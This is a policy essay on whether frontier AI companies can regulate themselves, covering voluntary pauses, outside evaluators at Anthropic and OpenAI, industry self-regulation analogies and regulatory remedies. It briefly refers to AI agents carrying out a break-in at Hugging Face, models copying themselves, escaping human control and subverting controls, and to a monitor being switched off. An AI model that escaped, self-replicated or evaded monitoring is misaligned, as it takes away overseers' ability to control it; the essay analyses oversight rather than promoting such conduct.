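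Outsiders also can't calculate how often companies choose caution, because they know about some of the pauses but not about the times a company considered stopping and carried on. Freedman and Hadfield write that if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet about its incidents, no independent institution would have discovered them. That is mostly right, although Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. There may also have been delays that nobody announced, which would make the companies' record better than it looks.

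### Promises made in advance

A promise to take precautions could be more reliable than a decision made under pressure. In July 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would do safety research, attack their own models to find weaknesses before releasing them, and pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that the companies had kept these promises unevenly. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, said most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mentioned this ability. Meta replied that it tested for a related ability, carrying out cyberattacks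 without human help.

Transformer relied on the judgement of a few critics rather than systematically scoring every company, and the article is now more than two years old. Its most useful observation came from Stein-Perlman, who said the promise to reward people who reported flaws was so vague that a company could exclude many kinds of flaw and still arguably comply. A company could therefore keep the promise without becoming much safer. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said companies did not publish the results of the attacks on their own models, so outsiders could not tell how thorough the testing had been.

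The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, assesses companies more systematically in its AI Safety Index. For the 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They worked mainly from public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All the companies did worst on existential safety, which includes preventing an AI system from escaping human control.

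The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems reached certain danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

Several of the reviewers who gave these grades are prominent for their worries about advanced AI, and a different panel might have given higher grades. Because the index relies heavily on published material, companies that publish more may also score higher. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models for anyone to adapt, since their customers add safety controls themselves. But the finding about pauses doesn't depend much on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the policies.

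Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their promises to pause, and then both paused. A company that has discretion over pausing can stop when doing so does little harm to its business or is obviously necessary, and continue when keeping a strict promise would hurt it. That fits the critics' claim that nobody can count on a pause. But discretion also had an advantage. OpenAI wrote that its framework was too narrow for the dangers it was now seeing in training, so a company that did only what its rules required might have paused less.

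### Why executives want everyone to slow down

The companies have paused parts of their own work and have increasingly asked for a slowdown that covers everyone. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The same week, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

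By August, the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing", and leaders and employees had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its staff. Anthropic used the word in two senses. Within a company, pacing means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means a process that stops companies from undercutting one another's precautions, which requires governments and companies to coordinate.

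In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

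Amodei does not propose to stop training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

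A company loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. Suppose two rivals each release a better model every four months. If one switches to every six months to allow more safety work, it releases two models a year while its rival releases three. If both switch, they stay level, and neither loses customers to the other.

A shared slowdown would still be expensive because companies would have to keep paying for computing power. They may also be unable to arrange it themselves. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to begin setting standards voluntarily because passing laws takes time.

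Anthropic took a similar position when it prepared to sell shares. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's filing that it would accept outside evaluators but would not take the other steps to pace development alone. He also understood Anthropic to claim in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Amodei had written in his September essay that companies must pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Both statements could be sincere, but a company that expects to lose without a technology is badly placed to decide alone whether to forgo it.

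Amodei seems to accept part of this. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But in the same essay, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained how he would find this out in time.

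Amodei also argues for acting without waiting for others, an approach he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Soon after Amodei announced Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, OpenAI promised to match it. But this approach works best for practices that are affordable and attract staff. A long pause would probably be neither affordable nor attractive to staff, because it would cut the value of employees' shares and leave some of them with less to work on.

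### Who disagrees

Some critics doubt that companies calling for a slowdown mean it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A company looks responsible when it asks for a collective slowdown, and it loses nothing if nobody agrees. This suspicion is reasonable, but an honest company that could not afford to stop alone would be right to make the same request. A better test of sincerity is whether the company supports specific laws that would bind it and takes the precautions it can afford in the meantime.

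Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect people from misuse by customers but do much less about Amodei's two worries, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and agents can escape from a laboratory as well as from a customer's computer.

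The governments whose help the plan requires were less welcoming. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes how President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and how the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. If the executives are right that only a collective slowdown makes sense, and governments will not arrange one, the companies have an excuse to continue at full speed.

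Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models on 30 November, five weeks after its filing, without waiting for an agreement. It was in a strong position to do so because it had just raised about $81 billion and had announced new models earlier that month, and it could keep training better ones during the pause. The pause will hurt its business more if a rival releases something its customers prefer. How long Anthropic waits after that will be stronger evidence about self-regulation than anything the companies did in the summer.

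## What outside evaluators and rules can add

Anthropic will decide for itself when its pause has lasted long enough, as OpenAI did with both of its pauses in training. An outsider could check such a decision, and a government could take it over altogether. But a company can bring in an outsider and still control what she finds, so the word "independent" means little without the answers to four questions:

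- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- What may the evaluator see?
- Who controls what the evaluator publishes?

An evaluator's access to a system and freedom to publish don't always go together. A university researcher who tests a chatbot on her own laptop can publish anything she likes, but she sees only what a customer sees. A company's internal auditor may see everything but be unable to tell anyone outside.

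### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that these details matter comes from factory audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 factories. For about half of them, picked at random, they changed several things together:

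- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A separate team went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. Factories under the new system then reduced their pollution by a modest average of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

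The experiment can't show which change mattered most. The factories probably cut their pollution partly because the board could punish them, so an honest report to an agency without that power might have changed nothing.

AI evaluators could copy the central fund fairly easily. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can do the work, and repeating the measurements would be hardest. A second team can check a chimney's emissions by putting a probe in it a week later, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic. A second team could repeat a developer's tests, but it would still have to judge what the results mean.

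### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies worked much as Gujarat's auditors did before the reform. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and needed each one rated, because many investors could only buy securities with high ratings. The bank chose and paid the agency, and it could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. America's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities that got this rating in 2006, 83% later lost it.

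The credit rating agencies published their ratings freely, so control over publication was not the main problem. Payment was a problem, but not the only one. In their models, the agencies gave too little weight to the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country. Many investors with their own money at stake made the same mistake. The agencies did much better with ordinary company bonds, although the borrower chose and paid for those ratings too.

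One likely reason for the difference is that companies that occasionally issue bonds are small customers, while a few banks brought the agencies much of their mortgage business. An evaluator of frontier AI has even fewer companies to work with, so it has more to lose by offending one.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that on-site inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Most outside tests of AI, by contrast, have used a remote connection to a model shortly before release. Such a test can't show whether the developer's staff read the alarms from its monitoring system.

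On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

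Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms followed a negotiation. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because the companies feared for their trade secrets.

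Anthropic chose METR, but METR does not depend on Anthropic for funding. METR says it runs on donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Still, an evaluator needs the company's cooperation and may worry about losing it by publishing harsh findings. In the E-Settle experiments, agents paid a flat fee were still biased, so donor funding probably protects METR from only part of that pressure.

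Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

### Two METR reports on automated research

METR published two assessments of Anthropic on 5 November. It had begun this work under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the removal, which it had the right to do.

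ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the assessment found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster and so increased the risk. That is a good reason for some secrecy, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and the public can't tell how much of the redaction served each purpose.

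METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's review shows a real benefit of outside evaluation. METR saw private evidence, has nothing to sell, and was less comfortable than Anthropic about where the models stood. Readers still can't fully follow METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR, but they no longer have to rely on the company alone. The report came almost four months after the date it describes. Anthropic had released several newer models by then, and METR had no power to delay any of them.

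### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes most of their terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
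| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms show how the details of an outside evaluation can matter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest employees to interview. However, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces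 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer knows that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. She can tell Apollo privately only if she is on the list. Even then, Apollo must find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo has no other evidence, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

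That right to describe the limits is valuable because readers who know that OpenAI declined to confirm something will trust the report less, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. But readers still won't know whether the missing information was about a broken monitor or a trade secret.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's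 main job.

OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The reply has some merit, since a company can't safely give dozens of outsiders full access in the first week, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. If it goes ahead with good access, it will address the most important step in the process.

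The current agreements are closer to research contracts than to an audit of the company. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December, Nightingale's researchers thought the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

A shortage of time or staff can limit an evaluator as much as a lack of access. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

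Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment instead of short visits, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body and, eventually, to the government, which would make the findings harder for a company to ignore.

### Three dismissed researchers

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI said the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

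The researchers see the company's attitude to outsiders as the larger problem. Mikita Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were discussing this when Altman had already promised employee-like access. After the November announcement, Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. All three think the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

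The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may also be giving evaluators less than it promised. The dismissed researchers have reason to think badly of their employer, and OpenAI has reason to describe a safety dispute as a breach of the rules. The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were fair.

Three OpenAI employees lost their jobs after working with outside evaluators. Whatever the reasons, this may discourage their colleagues from telling Apollo about a problem. A legal right to speak confidentially to an accredited evaluator would reduce their fear of losing their jobs. A promise from the company would do less, because the company would still decide what counted as an inappropriate disclosure.

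### How two other industries policed themselves

Evaluators report on one company at a time. An industry can also set up a body to supervise all its members, and two American examples had very different results.

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO inspects and grades each plant, using teams that include engineers from other companies. Chief executives hear the results in front of their peers. The public does not see the detailed reports, so operators can be frank with the inspectors.

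The book's title explains why operators accepted this. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. But embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and senior executives left. INPO's inspectors knew the plant well, but the owner acted only after the commission had used its power to close it.

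The chemical industry had a similar reason to act after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association made its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care, with codes on pollution, safety and other matters. In its first years, the programme required no outside inspection and had no serious penalty for members that ignored the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the plants of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their toxic emissions, adjusted for plant size and type of production, more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse records were also more likely to be members, which suggests that some valued the programme's reputation more than its rules. Gamper-Rabindran and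 Finger (2013) later found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants.

The same two economists found, however, that accidents were less common at members' plants. This may be because an explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its equipment, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Self-regulation may therefore help most where a company already bears much of the loss.

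Two industries are too few to establish a general rule, and AI differs from both. Like the nuclear operators, AI developers could all suffer for one company's accident. But American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share what they learned without helping a competitor. AI companies sell to the same customers and treat much of their safety evidence as a trade secret. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also lacks the backing of a regulator that can close a laboratory.

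### Matching remedies to the problem

The argument against self-regulation combines several pressures, and no single remedy relieves them all.

| Remedy | What it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed private auditors | Wide judgement and bias in risk estimates | The developer may choose and pay the auditor |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Losses that fall on outsiders | Insurers can't cover the largest disasters |
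| Industry body under a regulator | Competition between members | Depends on a regulator willing to punish |
| State power to block a release | Competition, and boards that don't resist | The state may judge badly and can't bind every country |

Under plans for licensed auditors, the government sets safety goals and approves private organisations to check whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot that lets the state approve up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.

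Private auditors may keep up with the technology better than a government department, but a developer would usually select and pay its own. If five licensed auditors compete for a few companies' business, a strict one may get no work, as a strict credit rating agency could have before 2008. Licensing helps only if the state withdraws licences from lenient auditors, and with catastrophic risk it may not find out which auditors were lenient until it is too late.

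A law could fix part of this by copying Gujarat. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would assign each one an auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard terms in *Frontier AI Auditing* to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and a body to supervise auditors. Several of these researchers work for organisations that could be doing the audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in the audit market growing.

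Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a well-paid and well-chosen auditor would have to accept much of what the company says without verifying it.

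Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk. Suppose the law made a developer insure against $500 billion of damage to other people, and the insurer estimated a 0.5% chance each year of having to pay the full amount. The annual premium would have to be at least $2.5 billion. If better safeguards reduced the chance to 0.2%, the developer could save up to $1.5 billion a year. The insurer loses money if its estimate is too low, so, unlike an auditor whom the developer pays, it has a strong reason not to lower the estimate to please the developer.

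But an insurer has no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else. It could collect premiums for years before learning that it had charged too little, and the managers who set the price might have left by then. If the damages exceeded the insurer's assets, it too would be unable to pay them in full. The United States partly solved this problem for nuclear power by requiring all reactor operators to contribute, up to a limit, after a serious accident at any plant. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to watch one another, though the public would still bear the largest losses.

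An industry body overseen by a regulator deals more directly with competitive pressure, because every member has to meet the same standard before it releases a model. A government would probably have to authorise this under competition law. The government would also have to stop the largest companies from writing standards that keep smaller ones out.

Only the power to block a release can stop a developer that has decided to go ahead. In the earlier example of five companies, the chance that at least one wrongly released a dangerous model was 67%. If a regulator also has to approve any release, and has the same 20% chance as each company of missing the danger, the chance of a dangerous release falls to about 13% (0.67 × 0.2). The regulator reduces the risk even though it is no better at spotting danger than the companies, because a dangerous release now requires two separate mistakes.

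A regulator's power to block models is less useful if the regulator makes the same mistakes as the companies, which is likely if it only reads the tests they send it. This is a strong reason to pair that power with evaluators who can run their own tests. Blocking can also do harm, because a regulator that wrongly stops one in five safe models delays useful products, some of which might save lives.

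Regulators also have interests. People blame them more readily for a disaster they allowed than for a cure they delayed, so they may be too cautious. This bias is the opposite of a developer's, which is useful as long as neither decides alone.

### What governments can require in late 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a voluntary promise rather than a rule, and NDTV Profit reported in September that nobody can enforce it in court. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's blog post on its four assessors presents them as supporting this commitment. The accord leaves so much to the companies that OpenAI can plausibly say its agreements satisfy it, even if they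 fall short of what Altman promised.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Charnock and colleagues explain that it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. This makes an outside check compulsory, which no accord does. But the developer hires the auditor, who checks compliance rather than whether a particular model is safe, so a company whose framework promised little could pass easily.

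The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer tried and failed to find an evaluator. The AI Act, which underlies the code, lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

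These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so they have little track record. Developers also don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so the Commission will often act only after release, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

Courts can force a company to hand over documents that no voluntary evaluator would see, but lawsuits usually take years and start after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

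### Doubts about regulators

A regulator can make a developer show that a model is safe and refuse permission if the evidence is poor, as drug regulators do. It doesn't have to know more than the developer to do this. It can also hire evaluators, as the UK has done at its AI Security Institute, though governments struggle to match the pay of AI companies. Many people in the industry still doubt that officials understand AI well enough to judge it, and a rule written this year may be out of date by the next.

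Officials can also learn things that no rulebook contains. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, in which Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspection at some factories but chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The inspections that the board's own staff had chosen found more of the extreme polluters, so the staff evidently knew something about where to look. AI regulators would need years of similar contact with developers to build that kind of knowledge, which is a reason to start before they face a very difficult decision.

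Close contact can also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, for example, congressional investigators found that the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated too much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An AI regulator that relied on developers for its tests, staff and understanding of the technology could easily end up in the same position.

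Chinese and European regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did, but the American grounding then lasted 20 months. Boeing lost billions of dollars while its main rival, Airbus, kept selling a competing aircraft. No AI company has chosen to hold back a finished product for close to that long. The American regulator had been too close to Boeing and acted only after two fatal crashes, but it still imposed a delay that Boeing is unlikely to have imposed on itself.

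Whether strict rules will drive development to other countries, the last common objection, depends on what the rules cover. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a model in its market, wherever it trained the model, so moving the laboratory doesn't avoid them. A developer can avoid them by staying out of the European market, but it then gives up the customers there. Developers also can't move quickly when they have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips and data centres.

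The objection is stronger for models that a company trains and uses only internally, since a rule about sales doesn't cover them, and strongest for developers in countries that reject the rules. An American licensing law would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI together, which would remove much of the pressure they put on one another. It wouldn't apply to Chinese developers, who could catch up during a long delay. A few weeks of compulsory testing would reduce American companies' lead only slightly, but a ban lasting years would probably need an agreement with China.
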